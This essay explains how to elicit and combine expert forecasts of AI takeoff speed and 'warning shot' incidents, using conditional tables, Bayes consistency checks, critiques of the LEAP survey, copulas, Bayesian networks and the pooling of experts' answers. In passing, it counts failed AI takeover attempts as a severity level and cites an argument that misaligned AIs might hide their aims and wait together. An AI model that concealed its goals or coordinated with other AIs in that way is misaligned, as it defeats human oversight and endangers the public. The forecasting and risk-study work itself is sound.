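Every future belongs to exactly one class. If progress stalls permanently after the automated coder, the future counts as gradual. The label is slightly odd, but without a rule for such cases the probabilities would not add up to 100%.

The expert gives each class a probability, then imagines each class in turn and answers the same question for each of the four severity levels: how likely is at least one AI failure of this level or worse between today and the arrival of superintelligence or the end of 2046, whichever comes first? The start date matters because the Hugging Face breach already counts as serious wrongdoing, so if the period began in January 2026, the answer for the two lowest levels would be 100% in every class.

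The invented answers below assign 20% to no takeoff and split the rest between gradual and fast takeoffs in the earlier forecaster's 70:30 ratio. They also keep the 80% and 20% chances of a warning shot, which here means major public harm or worse.

| | Gradual | Fast | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the class | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Minor damage or worse | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Serious wrongdoing or worse | 95% | 60% | 90% |
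| Major public harm or worse | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Failed takeover attempt | 20% | 5% | 2% |

The organiser then checks that the probabilities never rise as severity increases. An expert who gives a 20% chance to major public harm or worse and a 25% chance to a failed takeover attempt has made a mistake, because a failed takeover attempt counts as major public harm or worse even if it kills nobody.

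Passing this check may not prove much when different people answer the questions at different times. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave a 75% probability to an event that kills at least 100 people or costs at least $1 billion. By October, the page for Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) listed a version with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion at 40%. The probability is lower for the higher thresholds, as it should be, but nine months of news could explain part of the difference.

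The check also fails if the questions differ in anything besides severity. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, compares a question about an AI disaster that kills 100,000 people with one that requires a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The second could deserve the higher probability, even though its death threshold is higher, because it also counts disasters caused by people misusing AI and can be met by economic damage alone.

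Subtracting each answer from the one above it gives the chance that a given level will be the worst that happens. In a gradual takeoff, that is 80% − 20% = 60% for major public harm. Multiplying by the probability of the class gives 0.56 × 0.60 = 33.6%. The same steps fill in the joint distribution:

| Worst event before the endpoint | Gradual | Fast | No takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
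| Minor damage | 2.2% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 11.2% |
| Serious wrongdoing | 8.4% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| Major public harm | 33.6% | 3.6% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Failed takeover attempt | 11.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Total | 56.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 100.0% |

The expert should see this table before the organiser accepts the answers, because it contains claims the expert never made directly. For example, the chance of major public harm or worse comes out at about 60%. The table also implies that if not even minor damage occurs, there is a 76% chance that takeoff was fast (2.4 / 3.16, before rounding). An expert who finds that absurd can change the answers that produced it.

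### Giving points to the cells directly

An expert could instead divide 100 points among the 15 cells of the joint table. Either table takes 14 numbers. The conditional table takes 12 chances of a warning shot and two class probabilities, since the third class gets whatever probability remains. The joint table takes 14 cell values, since the last cell gets whatever points remain.

Experts have already used points for one column of such a table. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 AI experts judged 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, the research group MIT FutureTech had them divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the five years to 2030. Dividing points this way prevents an expert from giving a severe event a higher chance than a milder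 one that includes it.

Those answers assumed "business as usual", which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as a future in which organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. A similar condition in a takeoff survey would separate Ben, who expected a warning shot to slow AI down, from Anna, who expected no reaction.

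Whole percentage points are too coarse for rare events. In the joint table, a fast takeoff with a failed takeover attempt has a probability of 1.2%. Rounding that to 1% lowers the chance of such an attempt in a fast takeoff from 5% to about 4%, while rounding it up to 2% raises the chance to about 8%. Experts would probably round the 0.4% probability of a failed attempt without a takeoff to zero, which would treat the event as impossible. They can avoid this with the conditional table, where they estimate the probability of a rare event within each class.

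It also shows directly whether experts who disagree about takeoff speed agree about how speed affects warning shots. If they assigned points to the cells instead, they would have to calculate this from those points.

### The reverse check

The conditional table gives the probability of a warning shot for each takeoff speed, but people also have opinions about what a warning shot would imply about takeoff speed. Before showing the expert any results, the organiser can ask how likely a gradual takeoff would be if a warning shot had occurred. In the simpler example with two types of takeoff, the expert's earlier answers imply 90%, so an answer of 75% would be inconsistent with them.

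The 75% conflicts with the three earlier answers. If the expert changes only one of the four numbers, these are the possibilities:

| Number to change | Original answer | Answer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff, after a warning shot | 75% | 90% |
| Gradual takeoff, before any warning shot | 70% | 43% |
| Warning shot, if takeoff is fast | 20% | 62% |
| Warning shot, if takeoff is gradual | 80% | 26% |

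The required changes are large because moving from 70% to 75% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, while the expert's other answers give a ratio of 4. The expert might prefer several smaller changes. For example, a starting probability of 65% and warning-shot chances of 75% and 30% give a probability of 82% after a warning shot.

The organiser should not simply overwrite the 75%, because it might be the number the expert has thought about most. The expert may also have imagined a warning shot next month, which would be weaker evidence about takeoff speed than learning that one occurs at some point before the end. In that case, the organiser needs to reword the question and ask again.

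Another possible cause is confusion between a conditional probability and its inverse. The chance of a warning shot given a gradual takeoff is not the chance of a gradual takeoff given a warning shot. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(gradual, given warning) = P(warning, given gradual) × P(gradual) / P(warning)

The probability of a warning shot given a gradual takeoff equals the probability of a gradual takeoff given a warning shot only if the two events are equally likely overall, or if they never occur together. In the illustrative numbers, a gradual takeoff is 70% likely and a warning shot 62%, so the two conditional probabilities are fairly close, at 80% and 90%. They can be far apart for rarer events. In the larger table, a failed takeover attempt is 20% likely in a gradual takeoff, but a gradual takeoff is 87.5% likely after such an attempt. If an expert gives exactly the same number for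 the reverse question as for the original, the organiser should ask whether they have mixed up the two questions.

In an illustrative set of 1,000 imagined futures, 700 have a gradual takeoff, 620 have a warning shot, and 560 have both. The probability of a warning shot given a gradual takeoff is therefore 80%, while the probability of a gradual takeoff given a warning shot is about 90%.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress in the LEAP survey

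A scenario-indexed question replaces the short definition of a class with a description of a future. The organiser describes several futures, collects a probability for each, and asks the same question under each one.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses scenario questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), and the institute also surveys the public. The slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

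Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face breach. One question concerned an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
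| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts also expected rapid progress to raise the cybercrime losses Americans report to the FBI in 2031 from $46 billion to $70 billion. A survey without scenarios would not have shown these differences.

However, the forecast closest to a warning shot was not tied to any scenario. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Some forecasters did consider the link, writing that warning events might lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. But the 62% figure does not show whether the experts thought such events were more likely with slow or rapid progress.

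The panel's other answers don't determine the chance of a major harm event under rapid progress. Suppose rapid progress has a 23% probability, a figure based on an earlier LEAP survey, and a major harm event has a 62% probability overall. The Fréchet bounds then allow that chance to be anything from 0% to 100%. To narrow it down, the institute would have to repeat the harm question under each scenario.

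Even then, the answers would not forecast takeoff speed, because the scenarios describe how capable AI will be on one date, not how quickly it gets there. AI could reach the rapid scenario through four years of steady improvement. The slow scenario could be true in 2030 and a takeoff lasting a few months could still follow in 2035. To forecast takeoff speed this way, the organiser would have to write scenarios that describe how AI changes over time.

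Asking about each scenario separately shows where people disagree. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how fast AI would progress. If the same were true of warning shots, debating takeoff speed would leave most of the disagreement unaddressed.

Conditional answers are easy to misquote. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Someone who drops the "if" will report a 50% chance by 2050, but the two answers together suggest about 40% (half of 80%).

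### A share of votes is not a probability

The institute first reported the 23% for rapid progress as the average expert's probability, but respondents had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would in 2030 choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart these can be. Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

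0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

or 36%. Predicting the percentage of panelists is a third question, and the best answer depends on how the organiser scores it. In titotal's example, an expert should say 35% if the score penalises the square of the error, and 20% if it penalises the error itself. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

The institute corrected its report. It also defended asking about the panel, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal suggests asking experts for their own probability as well as a prediction about the panel. A survey on takeoff would need both, since people will probably argue about when takeoff began and ended.

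### Do the scenarios cover every future?

The class probabilities must add up to 100% before anyone can combine the answers into an overall forecast:

P(warning) = P(warning, given slow) × P(slow) + P(warning, given moderate) × P(moderate) + P(warning, given rapid) × P(rapid)

Leaving out the risk of catastrophe under moderate progress makes the overall risk much less certain. The same early LEAP survey gave 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. If these were probabilities, and the risk under moderate progress lay between the risks under slow and rapid progress, the overall risk by 2100 could be anywhere from 3.8% to 7.8%.

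Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that respondents could not choose "none of these". Bouchard thought even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stagnate would still have to choose it. Putting so much progress at the bottom of the scale might also lead people to expect more progress.

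Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that respondents chose the scenario that matched best, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. He added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true, and that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse.

His reply works for the probabilities of the scenarios but causes trouble for questions conditional on them. When people give the slow scenario a probability, "slow" covers every future closer to that scenario than to the others. But when they forecast warning shots under slow progress, they are likely to imagine the scenario as written. Suppose slow progress has a 30% chance, and in half of those futures AI stalls well short of the description. A warning shot has a 60% chance if the future matches the description and a 20% chance if AI stalls. The average across slow futures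 is 40%, but experts who picture the description will say 60%. Slow progress then adds 18 percentage points to the overall forecast of a warning shot, when it should add 12.

An organiser can avoid this by defining the classes with a rule, such as the 12-month rule above, and adding a separate class for futures that most people would forget. But a fourth takeoff class would raise the count of numbers to estimate from 14 to 19. Low participation can also be a limit. When Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute built a workshop around four scenarios set in 2030, about 20 people took part, but each question drew only five or six forecasters on average.

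### The pull of vivid detail

In the institute's summary of the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. These details help respondents imagine the same scenario, but they can distort their answers.

Each added detail makes a scenario less likely if all of them have to come true. If five details each have an 80% chance, given that the previous ones have come true, the chance of all five coming true is only 33%. But a detailed story can seem more believable than a bare statement, because it suggests how the future might come about. If respondents choose the scenario that matches best, not every detail has to be right, but they have to decide which details matter. One person might match a future with superhuman programmers and clumsy robots to the rapid scenario, while another might match it to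 the moderate one.

Details in a story can also affect how likely respondents think a warning shot is. If the story of a gradual takeoff mentions AI agents running power stations, respondents will find it easy to picture one shutting down a grid, but a story of a fast takeoff set entirely inside a laboratory gives them fewer ways to imagine a warning shot. The survey may then measure differences between the stories that have little to do with speed.

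The best way to keep incidental details from skewing the answers is to put the same ones in every scenario, or to leave them out. An organiser could also show half the respondents only the rule that defines each class, and the other half the rule with a story. If the two groups' answers differ substantially, the story is affecting them. Murphy said LEAP includes tests of how sensitive its results are to framing.

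The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording, especially for rare events. Bouchard cites the institute's earlier survey on human extinction by 2100, in which the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other unlikely events. Murphy regarded this as a difficulty in measuring low probabilities rather than a framing effect. Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about the bottom row of a conditional table.

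### Definitions that build in the answer

Kokotajlo suggested using warning shots to help define slow takeoff. That may capture what people mean by the term, but it makes a conditional table misleading. Suppose the organiser calls a takeoff slow only if it is gradual and includes a warning shot. In the illustrative numbers, slow takeoff then has a probability of 56%, and everything else has 44%, including the 6% chance of a fast takeoff with a warning shot. The chance of a warning shot rises from 80% to 100% in a slow takeoff and falls from 20% to 14% (6 / 44) otherwise. The link looks stronger even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed.

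Definitions can also overlap unintentionally. LEAP counts an ability as achieved only if AI performs about as reliably as professionals do. Its rapid scenario therefore describes AI that is reliable as well as powerful, which rules out some accidents by definition. Respondents might then give warning shots a lower probability in that scenario, even if they think rapid progress would make AI more dangerous. A scenario for takeoff speed should describe what AI can do and when, and leave open how often it fails.

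A question about warning shots should require the failure to become public before superintelligence arrives. An event in 2035 cannot warn anyone about a takeoff that ended in 2031, but it would still count in a question about harm by 2050. The question should also set an upper limit on damage, to exclude events that people cannot recover from. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity meets LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, so the disaster itself would resolve the harm question as yes.

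### Conditional pairs

Forecasting platforms can also ask conditional questions. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format that pairs a parent question with a child question. Forecasters predict the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no. In Metaculus' example, the parent was whether the search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether the value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not. Metaculus introduced the format to show links between events that individual forecasts can hide.

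A conditional pair and a forecast for the parent together supply all three numbers needed for a two-by-two joint table. The pair is also less ambiguous than a scenario, because somebody will resolve the parent question under stated rules. Its disadvantage is that the parent must have a yes-or-no answer, although Metaculus later allowed the child to be a quantity.

Three takeoff classes and four severity levels require 12 pairs of scenario questions, one for each combination of class and level. In each pair, forecasters estimate the chance of a warning shot at that level if takeoff is of that class, and the chance if it is not. They therefore give 24 conditional probabilities, while the conditional table needs only 12. The extra answers allow a consistency check, but different people may answer different pairs, leaving no one person responsible for an inconsistency.

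A platform could also use "Will AI cause major public harm before 2030?" as the parent and "Will takeoff be fast?" as the child. Forecasters would then state directly how they would update after a warning shot or its absence, and everyone would know by 2030 which of their answers applied. Running pairs in both directions would let the platform check one set of forecasts against the other. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series based on a method from the Forecasting Research Institute, similarly pairs a question about AI nearly wiping out humanity before 2100 with four nearer-term indicators.

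### Scoring the future that happens

Metaculus scores only the branch of a conditional forecast that occurs. If takeoff is gradual, nobody will know whether a forecaster was right about the chance of a warning shot in a fast takeoff.

This does not give forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose the score is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If someone believes the chance is p but reports q, their expected penalty is

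p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

This is lowest when q equals p. The chance that the branch won't occur doesn't change that, because the report affects the score only if the branch occurs.

Forecasters have less reason to think carefully about an unlikely branch. Someone who believes the chance of a warning shot in a fast takeoff is 20%, but carelessly reports 50%, adds (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 to their expected penalty if takeoff is fast. Averaged over fast and slow takeoffs, the mistake increases the expected penalty by 0.027 if the chance of a fast takeoff is 30%, but by only 0.0045 if it is 5%. Forecasters who think a fast takeoff is unlikely may therefore neglect that branch, even though it would leave people with the least time to react.

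Conditional forecasts on other topics can provide some evidence of skill. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) tournament was planned to cover about 60 conditional questions over 14 months, with forecasts for both branches of each. A good record there would show that someone can reason about hypothetical events, but not that they understand AI takeoff.

Catastrophes create a subtler problem, because there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. In the earlier invented example, a fast takeoff has a 20% risk of catastrophe with a warning shot and a 40% risk without one. A forecaster who thinks a warning shot has a 20% chance in a fast takeoff should expect a warning shot and no catastrophe with probability 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, and neither with probability 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. If forecasts are scored only when there is no catastrophe, warning shots occur in 0.16 / 0.64 = 25% of the fast takeoffs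 that are scored. The forecaster would do best by answering 25%, even though they believe 20%.

To reward careful answers about every branch, an organiser could score forecasters on how well they predict other experts' answers. LEAP's question about future panelists is a version of this, and the organiser could score every branch this way as soon as the survey closes. But a forecaster who correctly thinks the other experts are wrong would score best by giving their mistaken answer, so the organiser would still need to ask separately for the forecaster's own probability.

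## How is dependence elicited for durations, dates and larger models?

A rule that divides takeoffs at 12 months puts an 11-month takeoff and a 13-month one in different classes, but treats the 13-month takeoff like one that lasts ten years. Severity levels lose information in the same way. An organiser can avoid this by asking instead for the length of takeoff and the cost of the worst AI incident before takeoff ends. The same methods work for dates, such as the year in which the automated coder arrives and the year of the first incident that costs over $10 billion.

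The expert first gives a marginal distribution for the length of takeoff and another for the cost of the worst incident, assuming that a takeoff happens. In this invented example, the median length is two years, with a 10% chance of less than six months and a 10% chance of more than eight years. The median cost is $1 billion, with a 10% chance of less than $10 million and a 10% chance of more than $100 billion. The cost includes deaths, so the organiser has to decide in advance what dollar value to give each death. The expert then has to say how length and cost are related.

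### Three ways to ask

The shortest way to elicit dependence is to ask the forecaster for a correlation between −1 and 1. Spearman's rank correlation works well here because it uses only the rankings of possible futures by takeoff length and by incident cost, so a few futures with enormous losses cannot dominate it. A value of 1 means that a longer takeoff always comes with a costlier incident, and 0 means that cost has no overall tendency to rise or fall with takeoff length.

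A conditional quantile question gives the expert one quantity and asks about the other. For example, if takeoff lasts eight years, which is the 90th percentile of the expert's forecast, at what percentile would they expect the cost to fall? Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, convert the answer with this formula:

expected percentile = 50 + rank correlation × (given percentile − 50)

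An answer of 73 implies a rank correlation of 23/40, or about 0.58. An answer of 95 would imply a correlation above 1, which is impossible. Experts who give such answers have forgotten that an extreme takeoff usually comes with a less extreme incident.

The third method asks for a concordance probability. The expert imagines two futures picked at random from their forecast, and says how likely it is that the one with the longer takeoff also has the costlier incident. If length and cost are unrelated, the answer is 50%. Five imagined futures show how to count the pairs:

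| Future | Length of takeoff | Cost of worst incident |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 months | $50 million |
| B | 10 months | $2 million |
| C | 2 years | $8 billion |
| D | 4 years | $60 billion |
| E | 9 years | $900 million |

The longer takeoff has the costlier incident in seven of the ten pairs (all except A and B, C and E, and D and E), so the concordance probability is 70%. In practice the expert should use more than five futures and choose ones that are about equally likely instead of the most vivid.

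All three methods miss relationships that rise and then fall. An expert might expect the costliest incidents in takeoffs of about two years, because shorter ones leave little time for accidents and longer ones give developers time to prevent them. The correlation could then be close to zero even though knowing the takeoff's length would greatly help the expert predict the cost.

### From 70% to a joint distribution

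A copula describes how the variables in a joint distribution depend on each other, separately from their marginals. If an organiser replaces every length and cost with its percentile, the copula describes which percentiles tend to occur together. The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula, so the organiser can choose the two separately.

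The normal copula takes its pattern of dependence from the bell-shaped normal distribution, but works with any marginals. It needs only one number, which the organiser can calculate from the 70% answer. Subtracting the 30% of pairs that go the other way gives 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, a measure known as Kendall's tau. The correlation in the normal copula is then

sin(π × 0.40 / 2) = sin(π × (0.70 − 0.5)) ≈ 0.59

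This corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.57, so an expert who answered 70% here and the 73rd percentile in the conditional quantile question would be almost perfectly consistent.

If both marginals are normal on a logarithmic scale, the 0.59 can be used to forecast cost from the length of takeoff. A takeoff of eight years is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so the forecast for cost centres on 0.59 × 1.28 ≈ 0.75 standard deviations above its own median, or about $15 billion.

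| Length of takeoff | Median cost of worst incident | Chance it costs over $1 billion | Chance it costs over $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $67 million | 18% | 0.6% |
| 2 years | $1 billion | 50% | 6% |
| 8 years | $15 billion | 82% | 26% |

The choice of copula also matters. Two copulas with the same rank correlation can behave very differently at the extremes, as Werner and colleagues point out. The Clayton copula, another standard choice, ties low values together more tightly than the normal copula does, so it would suit an expert who thinks almost all of the fastest takeoffs happen without serious incidents.

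| | Normal copula | Clayton copula |
|---|---|---|
| Longer takeoff has the costlier incident | 70% | 70% |
| Cost is in the lowest half, if length is in the shortest half | 70% | 70% |
| Cost is in the lowest tenth, if length is in the shortest tenth | 38% | 61% |
| Cost is in the lowest 1%, if length is in the shortest 1% | 18% | 60% |

The concordance question and a question about medians would each have the same answer under both copulas, so an organiser who cares about very fast takeoffs without warnings has to ask about them directly.

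Werner and colleagues describe a method for such questions that insurance specialists reportedly found easy. The expert lists the possible causes of one extreme outcome, then estimates how likely each cause would be to produce the other extreme outcome as well. Suppose takeoff is in the shortest tenth, and the expert thinks there is a 60% chance that a secret breakthrough caused this and a 40% chance that a race between many companies did. The expert also thinks the cost would be in the lowest tenth in 70% of the secret breakthroughs but only 20% of the races. The overall chance of a cost in the lowest tenth is then 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 50%, about halfway between the values from the two copulas.

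### How well do people estimate dependence?

Clemen and Reilly tested the three methods on 58 business students in 1997. The students estimated how closely three pairs of monthly financial returns moved together. The true correlations were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. All three methods had an average error of about 0.25, and the students underestimated the two stronger correlations. The students found it slightly easier to state a correlation directly than to give the other answers.

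An error of that size could matter a lot here. The median cost in an eight-year takeoff is about $15 billion with a rank correlation of 0.57, but it would be about $5 billion with a correlation of 0.32 and $46 billion with 0.82. Such an error might not matter for every decision. Clemen and Reilly give the example of an airline deciding whether to buy an aircraft. When they changed the correlations by up to 0.25 in every possible combination, half of the resulting profit forecasts were within 7% of the original.

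In a larger study, *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six methods in two experiments. The participants, whom Werner and colleagues describe as MBA students with some basic statistical training, judged relationships such as those between height and weight or between the returns of different stocks. The table gives the results for five of the methods.

| Method | Result |
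|---|---|
| Direct correlation | Most accurate, easiest, and not prone to inconsistent answers |
| Seven-point verbal scale | Good accuracy and consistency |
| Concordance probability | Reasonably accurate, rarely inconsistent |
| Conditional probability | Fourth in accuracy, and among the worst for consistency |
| Joint probability | Least accurate, and often implied impossible correlations |

This raises doubts about conditional tables, which rely on conditional probabilities, but the students were estimating continuous quantities without seeing a table. Werner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave much more consistent conditional probabilities when they could see a table of joint probabilities. That is a good reason to show experts the table their answers imply.

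The students' results don't justify asking AI experts without statistical training to just state a correlation. The students already knew what a correlation was, and they were judging familiar quantities that vary across many people or months, whereas nobody has seen even one AI takeoff. The evidence is disputed even for people with statistical training. Werner and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Gokhale and Press as evidence that statisticians struggle to estimate a correlation from a scatterplot, but Clemen and Reilly cite the same study as evidence that people with statistical training do it reasonably well.

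The concordance question avoids technical terms, but Clemen and Reilly warn that it may be less useful for one-time events. Picking two futures is much harder to imagine than picking two men at random and comparing their heights and weights, and the answer may depend on which futures come to mind.

A verbal scale is probably the best starting point for these experts. On the seven-point scale, 4 means no relationship and 7 means a very strong positive one. The organiser converts the score to a rank correlation with (score − 4) / 3, so a 6 becomes 0.67. The organiser can then simulate a few hundred futures, show them on a scatterplot, and ask the expert whether the concordance probability they imply sounds right. Clemen and Reilly recommend combining methods in this way, and Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's answers from several methods can improve accuracy. According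 to *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, adding experts generally helps much more.

### Common causes and Bayesian networks

Takeoff length and incident cost might be correlated because both depend on something else, such as the number of AI developers, but the correlation alone would not show this. A Bayesian network represents such relationships in a diagram where each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values.

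Suppose there is a 50% chance of many developers. With many developers, a gradual takeoff and a warning shot each have an 80% chance. With few developers, each has a 40% chance. Neither affects the other, so an expert who knows the number of developers learns nothing about warning shots from takeoff speed. But someone who doesn't know the number of developers should give a warning shot a 67% chance in a gradual takeoff and a 50% chance in a fast one. A policy that slowed takeoff without changing the number of developers would leave the chance of a warning shot unchanged. Nobody could work this out from those two conditional probabilities alone.

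The difficulty is that the tables grow quickly. The number of probabilities an expert has to estimate for a node is

number of combinations of its causes × (number of its outcomes − 1)

For the worst incident, with four severity levels and the possibility of no incident, there are five outcomes. Each added cause multiplies the work:

| Causes of the worst incident | Combinations | Probabilities to estimate |
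|---|---|---|
| Takeoff class (3 options) | 3 | 12 |
| Also alignment difficulty (2) | 6 | 24 |
| Also number of developers (3) | 18 | 72 |
| Also strict regulation or not (2) | 36 | 144 |

A shortcut called leaky noisy-OR works for yes-or-no questions. The expert estimates how likely each cause would be to produce a warning shot by itself, plus a background chance for causes outside the model. If hard alignment alone gives a 50% chance, many developers alone give 30% and the background chance is 10%, the chance with both causes present is

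1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.10) = 68.5%

With the leaky noisy-OR method, ten causes require 11 estimates instead of 1,024. Werner and colleagues report an experiment in which people could switch on and off three causes of antigravity in an imaginary rock, and then estimated the causes' effects. Their estimates were most accurate with leaky noisy-OR and least accurate when they gave conditional probabilities directly.

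However, the shortcut assumes that causes act independently and never prevent a warning shot. If badly aligned AIs hide their aims, warning shots could be less likely when alignment is hard. Hubinger's argument also depends on a combination of causes, since similar AIs wait together only if they are misaligned and good at hiding it. An expert who takes these arguments seriously needs the full table for at least those causes.

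Networks can also use continuous quantities, with rank correlations in place of tables. Five quantities have only ten pairs, but the correlation an expert gives for one pair can limit the possible values for others. For example, in a normal copula, if two quantities each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. When Clemen and Reilly varied the correlations in their airline example, 5 of the 81 combinations were impossible. Software can warn experts when an answer is out of range, but they may find the limits hard to understand.

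The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which Manheim and colleagues summarised in 2022, maps how the main disagreements about AI risk are related. Its part on takeoff, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, treats jumps, an intelligence explosion and later economic growth separately. This is useful for forecasting warning shots because each could affect them differently. A jump might skip the stage when AI is dangerous but beatable, while an explosion that starts later might leave most of that stage intact.

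Connecting all three takeoff variables directly to incidents would require 64 probabilities. Two answers for the jump, two for the explosion and four patterns of growth make 16 combinations, and each combination needs four probabilities for the five incident outcomes, since the fifth follows from the others. A modeller could reduce this number by adding a node for the length of the dangerous but beatable stage. The takeoff variables would affect that length, and only the length would affect incidents. This works only if takeoff has no other effect on incidents, such as rushing developers into skipping tests.

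### When an expert cannot state the dependence

Some experts will give marginal distributions but say they have no idea how length and cost are related. Iskandar offers a way to report what their answers still imply. The method divides each quantity into slices and makes a grid of every combination. The marginals fix the total probability of each slice but not the probability of each cell. A computer then searches for the cell probabilities, consistent with these totals, that make the final answer as low and as high as possible.

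The calculation is simpler for a single event, such as a takeoff of less than a year in which no incident costs $1 billion or more. In the example, the chance of a takeoff that short is 26%, and the chance of a cost below $1 billion is 50%. The second row of the table is for a less certain expert, who gives 20% to 35% for the short takeoff and 40% to 60% for the low cost.

| | Independence | Normal copula with correlation 0.59 | Any dependence |
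|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marginals | 13% | 21% | 0% to 26% |
| Marginals given as ranges | 8% to 21% | 15% to 30% | 0% to 35% |

The last column gives the Fréchet bounds, which an organiser should publish whenever the expert cannot defend a particular copula. Publishing the whole table also shows readers that most of the uncertainty here comes from the unknown dependence, so more precise marginals would not help much.

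A rough answer about dependence can help much more. Suppose the expert with exact marginals says that, if takeoff lasts less than a year, there is a 60% to 90% chance that no incident costs $1 billion or more. Multiplying by the 26% chance of such a takeoff narrows the range for the joint probability from 0%–26% to about 16%–23%.

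## How should the answers of several experts be combined?

An organiser with a joint distribution from every expert may still want one forecast for the group. Averaging is the obvious method, but the result depends on which numbers the organiser averages. Suppose Expert A gives a gradual takeoff and a warning shot a 90% chance each, Expert B gives them a 10% chance each, and both experts treat the two events as independent. Averaging their joint probabilities gives a 41% chance of a gradual takeoff with a warning shot, and an 82% chance of a gradual takeoff given a warning shot. If the organiser instead averages their probabilities for takeoff speed, separately averages their probabilities of a warning shot at each speed, and combines the two, the figures are 25% and 50%.

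### Correlation between experts and within one expert

Expert A gives higher probabilities than expert B to both a gradual takeoff and a warning shot, so the two answers are perfectly correlated across the experts. But each expert considers the two events independent.

A and B disagree about takeoff speed, but their conditional tables also differ. If they shared one table, the line through their dots would put the probability of a warning shot at 100% in a gradual takeoff and 0% in a fast one, and both experts would reject those numbers. Experts who did share a conditional table would produce a rising line, but so would a panel where some people habitually give high probabilities and others give low ones.

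The reverse can happen too. These four invented experts all believe in a strong link:

| Expert | Gradual takeoff | Warning shot | Warning shot, if gradual | Warning shot, if fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| E | 40% | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| F | 40% | 40% | 70% | 20% |

Each expert thinks a warning shot is 50 percentage points more likely in a gradual takeoff. But their answers to the first two questions form a square on the scatterplot, with no correlation.

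People often observe that gradualists expect warning shots and that those who expect a fast takeoff do not, but this is a difference between people. The essays and debates of both groups are better evidence of how each person links takeoff speed to warning shots, because in them people explain why one event would make the other more likely.

### Averaging the joint tables

A linear pool is a weighted average of several experts' probabilities. With equal weights for A and B, it averages each cell of their joint tables:

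| | Gradual, warning | Gradual, no warning | Fast, warning | Fast, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Expert B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Average of the two tables | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Averaged marginals, multiplied | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

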